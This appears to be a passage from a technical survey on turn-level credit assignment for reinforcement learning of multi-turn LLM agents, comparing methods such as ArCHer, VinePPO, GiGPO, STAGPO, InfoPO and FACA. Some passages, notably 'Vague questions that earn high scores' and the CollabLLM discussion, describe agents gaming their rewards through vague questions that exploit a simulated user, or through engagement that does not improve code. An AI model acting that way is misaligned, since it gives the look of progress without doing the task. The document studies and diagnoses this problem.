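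## How can turns be scored without the hidden requirements?

ColBench supplies the hidden requirements as reference code that a critic can read, but most real requests come without a written version of them. A trainer can still estimate how much each turn contributed if a test judges the final program. One way is to train a critic that reads only the conversation. Another is to continue the conversation many times from the same turn and count how often the final program passes. A third is to compare messages from different conversations that had reached the same situation. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on games, shopping websites, booking services and mathematics. Only one of the methods, CollabLLM, has been tested on coding with a simulated user.

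### What does a turn's score estimate?

Giving a question credit implies a comparison with something else the agent could have sent. Zhang, whose survey covers work up to July 2026, writes the comparison out:

Δ = E[*R* after message *a* − *R* after message *a*′ | same state before the turn].

Here *a* is the message the agent sent and *a*′ is an alternative drawn from a stated reference distribution. After either message, the conversation continues with the same agent, user and tests. The result depends on the reference distribution. In the three-turn example, asking about duplicates scores 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 compared with not asking. Its advantage, which compares it with the policy's average message, is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2.

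Zhang proves that replaying both messages from the same restored state, under the same conditions, gives an unbiased estimate of Δ.

The restored state must include everything that affects what happens next, even if it does not appear in the text. This is easy on ColBench because the simulator's answers depend only on the reference code, the conversation so far and random sampling. For an agent that edits files, the trainer would also have to restore the files. With a human user, full restoration is impossible because the trainer cannot return the user to an earlier state of mind.

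Even with a language model, feeding the text back in may produce an internal state slightly different from the one stored during the original computation. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much their results vary.

### Learning a value at each turn boundary

A critic avoids replays by learning to predict the final result from the conversation so far. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, trained two such critics for language-model agents, a year before the same first author published SWEET-RL. One estimates the value *V*(*h*) of a history, and the other estimates the action value *Q*(*h*, *a*) of a message. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, training minimizes

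[*Q*(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *V*(*h*ₜ₊₁)]²

for every turn before the last. In the last turn, the terminal reward *R* takes the place of *V*(*h*ₜ₊₁). Training also moves *V*(*h*) toward the average *Q* of the messages that the current policy would write after *h*.

In this way, the test result spreads backward through the conversation. In the three-turn example, the critics first learn that conversations with an answer about duplicates pass 80% of the time. The question's action value then moves toward 0.8. Learning one estimate from a later one is called temporal-difference learning.

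ArCHer trains the agent on new messages that it writes for stored histories. The critics score each message, and REINFORCE applies the resulting advantage to every token in it. No user has to answer these messages, so ArCHer can reuse old conversations many times.

The experiments included Twenty Questions, in which the agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden word from a list of 157. The game deducts a point for every turn until the agent guesses the word. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, and ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turn-level credit, because PPO also discards its data after each update. The agent was GPT-2, which is far smaller than the models researchers have trained on ColBench.

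#### Generalized advantage estimation over turns

PPO trains a critic for *V* only and turns its predictions into credit with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). The calculation starts from the change in value across each turn:

δₜ = γ*V*(*h*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ) before the last turn, and δₙ = *R* − *V*(*h*ₙ) in the last turn.

It then adds later changes with shrinking weights:

*A*ₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

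The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, controls how much credit each turn gets for later changes in value. If γ is 1 and λ is 0, a turn's credit is the change in value across that turn alone. If both are 1, the intermediate values cancel and the credit is *R* − *V*(*h*ₜ).

These are the credits for two conversations from the three-turn example, using the exact values:

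| Conversation | λ | Question | Routine message | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, no bugs | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Asks, no bugs | 0.9 | +0.36 | +0.18 | +0.2 |
| Asks, no bugs | 1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Asks, buggy | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Asks, buggy | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.72 | −0.8 |
| Asks, buggy | 1 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Crediting the change in value gives the question +0.2 whether or not the agent later writes a bug, and always gives the routine message 0. If we instead subtract a value from the final reward, a later bug lowers the credit of every earlier turn. The averages are still correct, but credit in a single conversation can differ from them. After a question, the routine message gets either 0.2 or −0.8, which averages to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.

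Some luck remains even with λ = 0, from the user's replies and, in the last turn, from any guess the agent makes.

The drawback of λ = 0 is that it relies entirely on the critic. An untrained critic that predicts 0.6 for every history gives the question no credit, just like a critic that sees only the hidden requirements. With λ = 0.9, the question still gets 0.81 × (*R* − 0.6), which keeps most of the signal even with a bad critic.

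#### Counting turns instead of tokens

PPO for language models usually treats each token as a step. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that this forces both γ and λ to be 1. If a question comes 1,000 tokens before the test, a factor of 0.99 per token leaves only 0.00004 of the final reward. Token-level PPO therefore has to use *R* − *V* as the advantage, which includes all the later luck.

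Turn-PPO counts each complete message as one step. Its critic makes a prediction at the end of each incoming message, and every token in the agent's reply gets the same credit. Li and colleagues got the best results with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. Turn-PPO uses the same amount of compute as token-level PPO, but GRPO needs no critic.

They tested the method on WebShop, a simulated shopping website, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. These are the average rewards, which use different scales for the two tasks:

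| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | Training collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Training collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Training collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Having a critic made the largest difference, since both PPO versions avoided the collapses. Moving from tokens to turns helped on Sokoban but added only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop. Turn-PPO also changes the clipping that limits each update, applying the limit to a whole message when that message's probability shifts too far, so the gains may not all come from better credit assignment.

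A critic also removes the need for several attempts at the same task. On WebShop, Li and colleagues filled each batch of 256 attempts with 256 different tasks for PPO, but only 16 for GRPO. On ColBench, where all the attempts in an early group often have the same outcome, a critic could still learn from every failure. But the critic's learning rate had to be five to ten times the agent's, and small changes could make training fail.

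#### Adding token-level credit at a lower cost

*VETTA*, from October 2026, trains one critic with two outputs, one for the value before each turn and one for the value before each token. The turn output determines a message's average credit, and the token output only moves credit around within the message:

credit of a token = turn advantage + α × (token advantage − average token advantage in the message).

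Suppose a three-token message has a turn advantage of +0.2 and token advantages of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. With α = 1, the tokens' final advantages are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which still average 0.2.

The paper also includes new training runs of the earlier methods. In Sokoban, the agent here saw images and received a reward only for success. ScienceWorld is a text game about school science experiments. The success rates were:

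| Method | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 38.1% |
| Token-level PPO | 35.4% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 52.2% |

Here, moving from tokens to turns matters far more than VETTA's additions, but the result depends on the task. On WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, token-level PPO did slightly better than Turn-PPO.

A further WebShop experiment shows that such rankings can reverse when the critic's training changes. When the critic learned only one kind of value, turn-level credit gave a success rate of 68.0% and token-level credit 44.8%. When it learned both but the agent used only one, turn-level credit gave 59.8% and token-level credit 67.4%. Learning and using both gave 72.8%. The paper's error ranges come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

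VETTA's clearest practical result is a faster critic, which keeps only the first two layers (transformer blocks) of the pretrained model, out of 28 in the text experiments. This cut the critic's median time per training step from 152 to 20 seconds on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and from 92 to 8 seconds on WebShop, with higher success rates than the full critic. But a web page or a room description shows fairly directly how far the agent has got, and judging whether a question about a function will matter may take more than two layers.

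### Replaying the conversation from a turn

A critic can predict results well overall and still be poor at comparing messages. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) showed this for models that solve mathematics problems step by step. The PPO critic explained 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards, but for most of training it picked the best of five possible next steps, sampled from the same point, about as often as chance. The researchers estimated the true value of each step from 256 continuations.

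VinePPO replaces the critic with replays. It feeds the text up to a given point back into the model, samples *K* continuations and averages their rewards:

*V̂*(*h*) = (*R*₁ + … + *R*_K) / *K*.

A step's credit is the change *V̂*(*h*ₜ₊₁) − *V̂*(*h*ₜ), with the actual reward replacing the first term at the last step. (Zhang gives the credit as *R* − *V̂*(*h*ₜ), which would leave luck from later steps in every score.) The continuations are used only to estimate values, not to train the model. The gradient is unbiased for any *K* because the calculation uses no learned predictions.

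With *K* = 9, VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and leave-one-out on two mathematics benchmarks. Its training steps took up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But it needed far fewer steps, so it matched PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times as fast with the larger model and 3 times as fast with the smaller.

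#### How many replays does a conversation need?

Since the standard error of a pass rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*), bringing it down to 0.1 in the three-turn example takes

0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² = 16 continuations after asking, and
0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² = 24 continuations after not asking.

The difference between the two estimates then has a standard error of about 0.14. The true gap of 0.4 would usually be distinguishable from noise, but the effect of a question that raised the pass rate by only 0.1 would not.

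With VinePPO's nine continuations, the question's estimated advantage of +0.2 has a standard error of 0.21, about half the 0.4 standard deviation of *R* − 0.6. The routine message no longer gets exactly 0, because its credit is the difference between two separate noisy estimates.

Nine samples work better in mathematics, where Kazemnejad and colleagues' estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. An average of nine passes and fails can be that accurate only if most true values are close to 0 or 1. In a coding conversation with an open requirement, values are more likely to lie in between, where estimates are noisiest.

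The compute required grows with the square of the conversation's length, because the trainer must replay the rest of the conversation from each turn. Nine continuations from each turn of a three-turn conversation require 9 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 54 extra agent messages. A ten-turn conversation requires 495, plus the simulator's replies and 90 test runs.

On ColBench, replay would also use the hidden requirements indirectly. Each continuation keeps the same reference code, so the average reward estimates *V*(*h*, *c*), the value that a privileged critic learns. The simulator and the tests supply the hidden information, so replay doesn't require training a critic.

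#### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied forward sampling to conversations with a simulated user. They score each message by the average reward of the whole conversations that could follow it:

score(*a* | *h*) = E[*R*\* | *h*, *a*].

This is an action value, but *R*\* combines a task score with a penalty of up to 1 for long conversations and a language model's score, from 0 to 1, for qualities such as engagement. An agent can therefore earn credit for a question that makes the conversation more engaging without improving the code.

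To save computation, Wu and colleagues limit how many turns they simulate after each message. A short limit can end the simulation before the result that matters. In the three-turn example, a simulation that ran one turn past the question would stop at the routine message, before there was any code to test.

Wu and colleagues used the scores as rewards for PPO and to choose preferred and rejected messages for DPO. The DPO version resembles the second stage of SWEET-RL, except that it ranks the messages using simulated futures instead of a critic.

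Their coding task uses 600 problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B had a pass rate of 9.3%, which rose to 11.0% with a prompt to ask follow-up and clarifying questions. Training raised the rate to 12.3% with DPO on conversations generated in advance, 13.0% with DPO on new conversations and 14.0% with PPO. Even if all 600 problems served as the test set, PPO's 3-point lead over prompting would be only about 1.6 standard errors.

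These results don't show that forward sampling beats trajectory-level credit, because neither of the untrained baselines learned from whole-conversation rewards. Wu and colleagues also compared forward sampling with scoring each message by itself on document editing, and forward sampling gave better documents. They also had 201 people write documents with an assistant, and those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time.

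### Comparing turns that reached the same situation

If several conversations pass through the same situation, a trainer can, without new sampling, compare what the agent did there. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) added this comparison to GRPO in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* and called the method GiGPO. It samples a group of attempts at one task and looks for identical states, such as the same web page or room. In each of these states, it compares the discounted rewards that followed each action, then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO score.

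One example is a page of search results on WebShop. In the first attempt, the agent clicks the second item, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. In the second attempt, it clicks through to the next page and eventually fails. All three clicks started from the same page. Clicking the first item ranks highest because it came closest to the success, followed by clicking the second item and then clicking through to the next page. GRPO would score both item clicks in the successful attempt equally.

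Finding the repeated states adds less than 0.002% to training time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO succeeded more often than GRPO on both ALFWorld (90.2% vs. 77.6%) and WebShop (75.2% vs. 66.1%). The later experiments in *VETTA* were less consistent. GiGPO beat GRPO by 35 points on Sokoban when only success earned a reward, but lost by 13 points when intermediate steps also earned rewards.

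In a conversation, only the opening request is certain to repeat exactly. All the agent's first messages would form one group, and their scores would be the same as under GRPO except for the discount. After the first message, the user's replies and the agent's wording make almost every history unique, so GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

#### STAGPO: grouping by a written summary

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with this by having the agent write a structured note, hidden from the user, before each message. The note records what the task needs, what information is missing and what the agent has tried. Their method, STAGPO, reduces the note to a short key. For a restaurant booking, the key contains the type of service, the pending action, which details the agent knows and how its last tool call turned out. It leaves out the details themselves, so a conversation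 about a table for two can match one about a table for six.

Turns with the same key form a group if they come from at least three of the eight conversations sampled for a task. For turn *t* of conversation *i*, which has *T*ᵢ turns and ends with reward *R*ᵢ, the calculation is

*G*ᵢ,ₜ = γ^(*T*ᵢ − *t*) *R*ᵢ,

*A*ᵢ,ₜ = (GRPO score of conversation *i*) + ω × (*G*ᵢ,ₜ − group average of *G*) / σ.

Here γ is 0.95, ω is 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for the task. STAGPO limits the second term to between −3 and 3 before weighting it. Turns without a group keep the plain GRPO score.

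In one of Bao and colleagues' illustrations, three conversations reach a point where the agent still doesn't know the booking day. Two agents ask for it and succeed, while the third tries to book without it and fails. The group average is 0.544 and σ is 0.5, so the failed booking attempt gets −1 from GRPO and −0.544/0.5 = −1.09 from the comparison, or −2.09 in total.

STAGPO subtracts an estimated value from the final reward, so luck in later turns still affects every turn's score. It also does little for the first question in a conversation. In the three-turn example without a discount, all the agents start in the same situation, so STAGPO gives that question the same score as GRPO. It becomes useful in turn 3, where it can separate agents that know the user's preference (average reward 0.8) from those that don't (0.4).

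Subtracting one group average from another would give the first question its true advantage, 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. *VETTA* mentions a method, GAGPO, that uses grouped rewards this way to estimate changes in value.

#### How much did the grouping help?

Bao and colleagues tested STAGPO on ToolWOZ, where an agent books restaurants, hotels and trains for a simulated user. In the main comparison, each sentence the user wrote after the opening message had a 40% chance of being lost. With Qwen3.5-2B, STAGPO succeeded in 76.8% of conversations and GRPO in 72.0%. With Qwen3.5-4B, the rates were 81.5% and 74.8%.

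The two methods did not start from the same model. STAGPO began with a short round of fine-tuning on 33 of the model's own successful conversations, and GRPO began without it. Further runs with the 2B model separate the two effects:

| Method | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| GRPO, agent also writes notes | Not reported | 60.1% |
| STAGPO | 67.1% | 76.8% |

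After the fine-tuning, grouping the turns added 16.7 points, and writing the notes without grouping added nothing. But the fine-tuning also lowered GRPO's score by almost 10 points, and without it STAGPO did worse than GRPO. The fairest comparison is between each method's best recipe, where STAGPO led by 4.8 points. Each recipe had three training runs, and the worst STAGPO run, at 75.7%, was just ahead of the best GRPO run, at 75.2%.

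For the 4B model, GRPO reached 77.2% when it started from the same fine-tuning, which reduces STAGPO's lead from 6.7 points to 4.3. When the user's replies were complete in both training and testing, the two methods scored almost the same, at 88.1% and 87.9%. These 4B results come from single runs.

The fine-tuning probably helps STAGPO by making the notes more consistent. During training, the share of turns that belonged to a group rose from 30% to 48% with fine-tuning but fell from 24% to 19% without it.

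STAGPO needs no critic and no extra conversations, but the agent has to write a note before every message, and researchers have to design the key for each domain. Restaurant bookings suit this well because they all need the same few details, but ColBench functions have different hidden requirements in every task. One agent might note that it knows what to do about "duplicates" and another that it knows what to do about "repeated items", so their turns would not match.

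### When recorded conversations are misleading

Replays compare two messages from the same restored state, but grouping relies on what the agent happened to do in each conversation. Zhang gives an example in which such records are not enough to determine even whether an action helps or harms.

To put it in terms of coding, suppose the records come from a human programmer who knows something about each client that the text doesn't show. Half the clients are exacting and half are impatient. The programmer asks the exacting clients a question and never asks the impatient ones, and all the programs pass. The records are then compatible with two different worlds:

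| Client | What the programmer did | Recorded result | Opposite choice, world 1 | Opposite choice, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacting | Asked | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Impatient | Did not ask | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In world 1, asking turns a fail into a pass for exacting clients and changes nothing for impatient ones, so its average effect is (1 + 0)/2 = +1/2. In world 2, exacting clients would have been satisfied without being asked, and a question would have driven impatient ones away, so the average effect is (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2. Both worlds produce the same records, so collecting more records would not distinguish them.

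The problem arises because the programmer's choice depends on something missing from the text. An agent in training chooses its messages from the history alone, so two messages can be compared fairly among its own conversations with exactly the same history, as long as both have some chance of occurring after it. Given the history, the agent's choice is independent of anything hidden, which is the same condition that makes privileged critics safe.

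STAGPO's groups don't automatically meet this condition, because the key leaves out most of the history. Suppose a key for coding conversations records only that the user's preference about duplicates is unknown. In half of the group, the agent hasn't asked about the preference yet and asks now, and 80% of these conversations pass. In the other half, the user has already said "I don't know", so the agent writes the code, and 40% pass.

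The group average is 0.6, so writing the code scores −0.2 on average. Yet asking the same user again would not have raised the pass rate above 40%. Training would therefore discourage the agent from writing the code and encourage it to repeat a question that the user can't answer. A key that also recorded the earlier question would prevent this, but longer keys match less often. A trainer could look for such errors by replaying a sample of the grouped turns.

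## Can the user's replies show which turns helped?

A user's reply can be evidence about the agent's message just before it, and it arrives before any tests run. If the user supplies a missing requirement, the agent's question probably helped, and if the user objects to a misunderstanding, the agent probably made a mistake. Such replies also occur in groups of conversations that all fail, where comparing test results gives no turn any credit.

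To use this evidence, training has to turn each reply into a number. InfoPO, the method Kong and colleagues tested on ColBench, does this by measuring how much the reply changes what the agent writes next.

### How InfoPO scores a reply

After a conversation ends, InfoPO goes back to each message that the agent wrote in response to a reply. It computes the message's probability twice, once with the reply in the history and once with the text "No information found." in its place. The information gain of turn *t* is the average difference in log-probability per token,

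gainₜ = (1/*L*) Σₗ log [π(*w*ₗ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *w*₁…*w*ₗ₋₁) / π(*w*ₗ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, ∅, *w*₁…*w*ₗ₋₁)],

where *o*ₜ is the user's reply, ∅ is the placeholder, and *w*₁ to *w*_L are the tokens of the agent's next message. The credit goes to *a*ₜ, the message that drew the reply. The calculation needs no new messages from the agent or the user, but it made training take about 1.6 times as long on average.

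InfoPO then adds the information gain to the ordinary GRPO score:

credit of turn *t* = GRPO score + β × *g* × (gainₜ − mean gain in the group) / (standard deviation of the gains),

*g* = σ(−*s*/*T*).

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the group's outcome rewards, σ is the logistic function, and β and *T* are constants. The factor *g*, which Kong and colleagues call a gate, is largest when all the outcomes are the same.

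On ColBench, β is 0.3 and *T* is 0.5. The weight on information gain, β × *g*, is 0.15 when all five conversations in a group have the same outcome and about 0.08 when passes and fails are almost evenly split, so the gate never reduces it to zero there. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, *T* is 0.05, and a single success in a group of five reduces the weight almost to zero.

### When the agent uses an answer later

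Suppose the agent in the three-turn example asks about duplicates, the user wants them removed, and the agent writes the code straight away. Without the reply, the agent would have removed duplicates half the time. The reply therefore doubles the probability of the program the agent wrote, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to its log-probability. Dividing by length gives 0.007 per token for a 100-token program. If the next message were 20 tokens long, the same doubling would give 0.035 per token, so the question's credit depends partly on the length of the next message.

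With the routine turn back between the answer and the code, the agent's next message confirms the function's name. That message is equally likely with or without the answer about duplicates, so the question gets no credit. The routine turn gets none either, because the earlier answer stays in the history when InfoPO replaces the reply about the name, and the code is just as likely as before. InfoPO therefore never measures the answer's effect on the code, even though that answer decides whether the program passes.

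InfoPO compares gains within a group, so a good question with a gain of zero can get negative credit. If one turn in a group has a gain of 0.2 and three have a gain of 0, the normalized scores are +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. When every outcome in the group is the same, the question about duplicates then gets a credit of about −0.09.

A real agent often repeats the user's answer before using it, for example by confirming that it will remove duplicates. The question would then get some credit, because the confirmation would be unlikely without the answer. An answer can also get credit if it prompts a follow-up question. But on ColBench, an agent may ask several questions before it writes any code, and only the last answer comes directly before the program.

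This case contradicts a theorem in the InfoPO paper. Theorem 2 supposes that the user has one of *M* equally likely intentions and that the agent identifies the right one with probability at least 1 − δ. It states that the expected total information gain, before division by length, must then be at least

log *M* − *h*(δ) − δ log(*M* − 1),

where *h*(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. An agent that always asks about duplicates and follows the answer identifies the user's wish every time. With *M* = 2 and δ = 0, the bound is ln 2, but with a routine turn in between, the total gain is 0.

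The example meets the theorem's assumptions, since the user's wish is independent of the request and the agent learns about it only through replies. The mistake is in the proof, which splits each message's dependence on past replies into a part due to the latest reply and a part due to earlier ones, then drops the second part. In the example, that part is the whole ln 2. Kong and colleagues justify dropping it with an inequality for directed information, a measure of how much one sequence influences another, but directed information as James Massey defined it in 1990 includes both parts.

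A trainer could correct this by replacing a reply and recomputing the probability of every later message, including the code. This would take more computation but no new conversations. It would still miss the effect of an answer that the agent had repeated in its own words, because the repetition would remain in the history.

A separate problem is that the placeholder can inflate the gain. Kong and colleagues prove that the expected gain equals the mutual information between the reply and the next message, which is how much one reveals about the other on average. Their proof compares the actual reply with an average over all the replies the user might have given, and the placeholder does not reproduce that average. Suppose an agent shown "No information found." repeats its question 90% of the time and writes code 10% of the time. The program that removes duplicates is then 20 times as likely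 with the real reply, so the gain is ln 20, or about 3.0, instead of 0.69. Most of that gain comes from the agent's decision to write code at all, which any clear answer would have prompted.

Kong and colleagues tried three other placeholders, including random tokens, and found average gains within 6.5% of the original. This shows the placeholder's wording matters little, but all the placeholders stand for a missing answer, so the test does not address the problem.

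The gain also doesn't depend on whether the reply is correct. GPT-4o followed the simulator's misleading answer about `demographic_stats` in its code, and the question that drew that answer would probably have earned credit.

### InfoPO's results on ColBench

Despite these flaws, InfoPO produced the best agents in Kong and colleagues' comparison. The strongest trajectory-level baseline was Search-R1, a method developed for search agents, with one model and RAGEN, which filters training conversations by how much their outcomes vary, with the other. These are the shares of ColBench tasks solved:

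| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| Best trajectory-level baseline | 35.2% | 36.1% |
| InfoPO | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| InfoPO without the gate | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| InfoPO without normalized gains | 29.8% | 39.5% |

With 1,000 test tasks, the leads of 7.4 and 7.8 points over the best baseline are each about 3.5 standard errors, not counting variation between training runs. The comparison does not include InfoPO with only the information term removed, so some of each lead could come from other differences between the methods.

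Most of the lead disappears without the gate. This is surprising, since the gate varies the weight by less than a factor of two on ColBench. If the version without the gate used the full weight of 0.3, information gain counted two to four times as much as in the standard version. The lead may then have shrunk because the weight was too high, rather than because the weight needs to adapt to each group.

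SWEET-RL was not among the baselines, and its 40.4% came from a different base model and simulated user, so the scores don't show which method is better.

Kong and colleagues also trained agents with information gain alone, without test results. They report that the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent solved 34.2% of the tasks but passed only 28.5% of the tests. At least one figure must be wrong, because a solved task passes all ten of its tests, so the share of tests passed cannot be lower than the share of tasks solved. The Qwen3-4B agent solved 28.5% of the tasks and passed 34.5% of the tests, which suggests that someone swapped the two numbers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

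If so, information gain alone roughly doubled the success rate of both models, to 28.5%. Rewarding replies that change the agent's next message would then have taught the models something useful about ColBench even without test results. Adding the test results raised success by another 14 to 15 points.

### Measuring information about the user's goal

If the trainer knows what the user wants, there is no need to wait for the agent to use an answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. They reward each question by how much the exchange raises the probability of the user's true goal *G*,

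(1/*L*) [log *P*(*G* | *x*, question, answer) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)],

where *x* is the conversation so far and *L* is the length of the written goal. If the goal is to remove duplicates, the question earns ln 2 before division by length as soon as the user answers, whatever the agent writes next.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers. Asking the customer to confirm a choice already made earns −0.05, while asking for the missing payment method earns +0.65.

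With the trained model's help, the agent finished 17.8% of tasks, compared with 15.4% when nobody asked extra questions. The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task. Before training, it asked 4.2 and slightly lowered the agent's success rate. The 2.4-point gain could be chance, because there were only 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Across five different agents, the average gain was 3.7 points.

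*CIGPO* (2026) applies a similar reward to agents that read several pieces of evidence before answering a question. It uses a frozen model to measure how much each piece raises the probability of the known correct answer.

On ColBench, the reference code could serve as the goal, but it contains details that don't affect the tests, such as the names of internal variables. An agent could earn information gain by asking about these details without improving its chance of passing.

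### Scoring the user's reaction

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, treat the user's next message as a reaction to what the agent has just done. Their method, FACA (Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment), relies on a user simulator that attaches a private label to each reply. The agent never sees the labels, which training converts into scores:

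- Confirming a proposal, giving a requested fact or closing the conversation scores +1.
- A vague or malformed reply scores 0.
- Asking for an explanation, challenging a solution or changing the request scores −1.

FACA compares each score with those at the same turn number in the other conversations about the task:

credit of turn *t* = GRPO score + 0.5 × (reaction score − average at turn *t*) / (standard deviation at turn *t*).

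Suppose that in a group of eight, six users give the requested fact in turn 1 and two ask what the agent means. The average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The six clear questions each gain 0.29 credit, and the two confusing ones each lose 0.87.

Zhao and colleagues tested FACA on nine sets of tool-use dialogues, not on collaborative coding. Their control used the same simulator and starting model but learned only from the final outcome. The success rates are averages over three training runs:

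| Test tasks | 8B, outcome only | 8B, FACA | 14B, outcome only | 14B, FACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, τ²-bench | 30.7% | 41.2% | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Telecom, τ³-bench | 29.8% | 53.5% | 50.6% | 82.7% |
| Average of the other seven sets | 35.9% | 38.6% | 43.7% | 44.0% |
| Average of all nine | 34.7% | 40.6% | 42.5% | 52.7% |

Overall, the 8B model gains 5.91 points and the 14B model gains 10.22. Telecom tasks account for almost two thirds of the 8B model's gain and nearly all of the 14B model's, although the reinforcement learning used only airline and retail tasks.

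Zhao and colleagues suggest that reactions are more informative in Telecom because users carry out instructions on their own phones and report what happened. An airline customer usually can't see whether the agent has made the right change in a database.

Much of FACA's gain may also come from recovering from one type of mistake. In one run with the 14B model, FACA succeeded and the control agent failed on 73 of the 114 Telecom tasks in τ²-bench. In 68 of those, the control agent failed because it used up the errors the benchmark allows. In the example that Zhao and colleagues print in full, it repeatedly tried to operate the user's phone with tools that only the user could run.

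They also checked whether the content and timing of the reactions matter, using one training run of the 8B model for each condition:

| Reaction scores used in training | All nine sets | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the preceding turn | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| None | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Randomized | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Reversed in sign | 15.1% | 17.1% |

Randomizing the scores or moving them to the wrong turn removed the whole gain. This is good evidence that the reactions contain information about particular turns, though single runs give only a rough estimate of how much.

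FACA can credit a question even if the agent doesn't use the answer until later, because it assigns the credit as soon as the user responds. But the score doesn't depend on how important the answer is. In the three-turn example, the user's answer about duplicates scores +1, and so does a confirmation of the function's name. If the users in a group all give straightforward answers, every score is the same and the comparison gives no credit. This could happen often on ColBench, where the simulator mostly answers the question or says it doesn't know.

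Real users don't label their replies, so a deployed version would need a model to infer their reactions from the text. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) observes that coding agents still get feedback mainly from old interaction logs, even though reactions to the current agent's behavior would be particularly valuable.

### Vague questions that earn high scores

An agent trained on the user's replies can learn to get rewarding replies without learning what information it needs. Deng and colleagues saw this in preliminary experiments. Their cooperative simulated user answered general questions, such as whether there was anything to add, by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The model soon asked such questions repeatedly. These questions produced high information gain in training but did not help in more complex tasks that required precise questions.

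Deng and colleagues fixed this by training with a stricter simulator, which answers a vague question with "No, that's all" or asks the agent to be more specific. They kept the cooperative simulator for the final test.

Training on test results alone would not have prevented the problem, which comes from the simulated user as much as from the reward. If a vague question makes the simulator reveal a requirement, asking it raises the chance of passing the test with that simulator.

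Kong and colleagues tested InfoPO for the same behavior. They compared questions about a specific missing item, such as an order number, with general ones such as "Could you tell me more?" Among the 10% of turns with the highest information gain, 58.8% were specific questions and 12.4% were general ones. Without the gate, the shares were 32.3% and 31.2%, and the average conversation grew from 10.4 to 13.5 turns.

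The full method therefore favored specific questions, but general ones still averaged an information gain of 0.20, compared with 0.36 for specific ones. The items that counted as specific, such as phone numbers and reservation codes, also come from customer service. Coding questions are harder to sort this way, because a broad question about edge cases may be the right one to ask.

### Scoring the questions themselves

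Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) reward a question for its own qualities rather than for the reply it gets. They trained an 8B model, CLARITI, to ask one round of questions about a software issue with some details removed. A separate coding agent then receives the answers and tries to fix the software.

They decided against using the final test result as the reward. Each set of questions would have required a full run of the coding agent, with up to 30 steps, and the result would not have shown why a question helped. Their reward instead averages four scores:

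- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the shortened issue does not already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share that are neither generic nor repetitive.
- **Answerability:** the share that the full issue answers.
- **Relevance:** the average importance of the information requested.

The importance weights come from an earlier experiment that removed different kinds of information from issues and recorded how often the coding agent succeeded. Error messages received the highest weight. The reward therefore still draws on test results, but the coding agent doesn't have to run during training.

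The order of the checks matters because a question set that fails one check gets no credit from the later ones. Without the first check, the model could ask about facts already in the issue, such as the exit code of a failed build. These questions are always answerable, so they would score well on answerability without giving the model any new information.

The coding agent succeeded on 22.4% of 250 issues without questions and 41.6% with the full issue. CLARITI's questions raised the rate to 36.8%, about the same as the 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, but CLARITI asked fewer on average (3.0 versus 5.1). When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI without the answerability score, the success rate fell to 24.4%. Training without the relevance score gave 32.0%, a smaller drop that could be due to chance.

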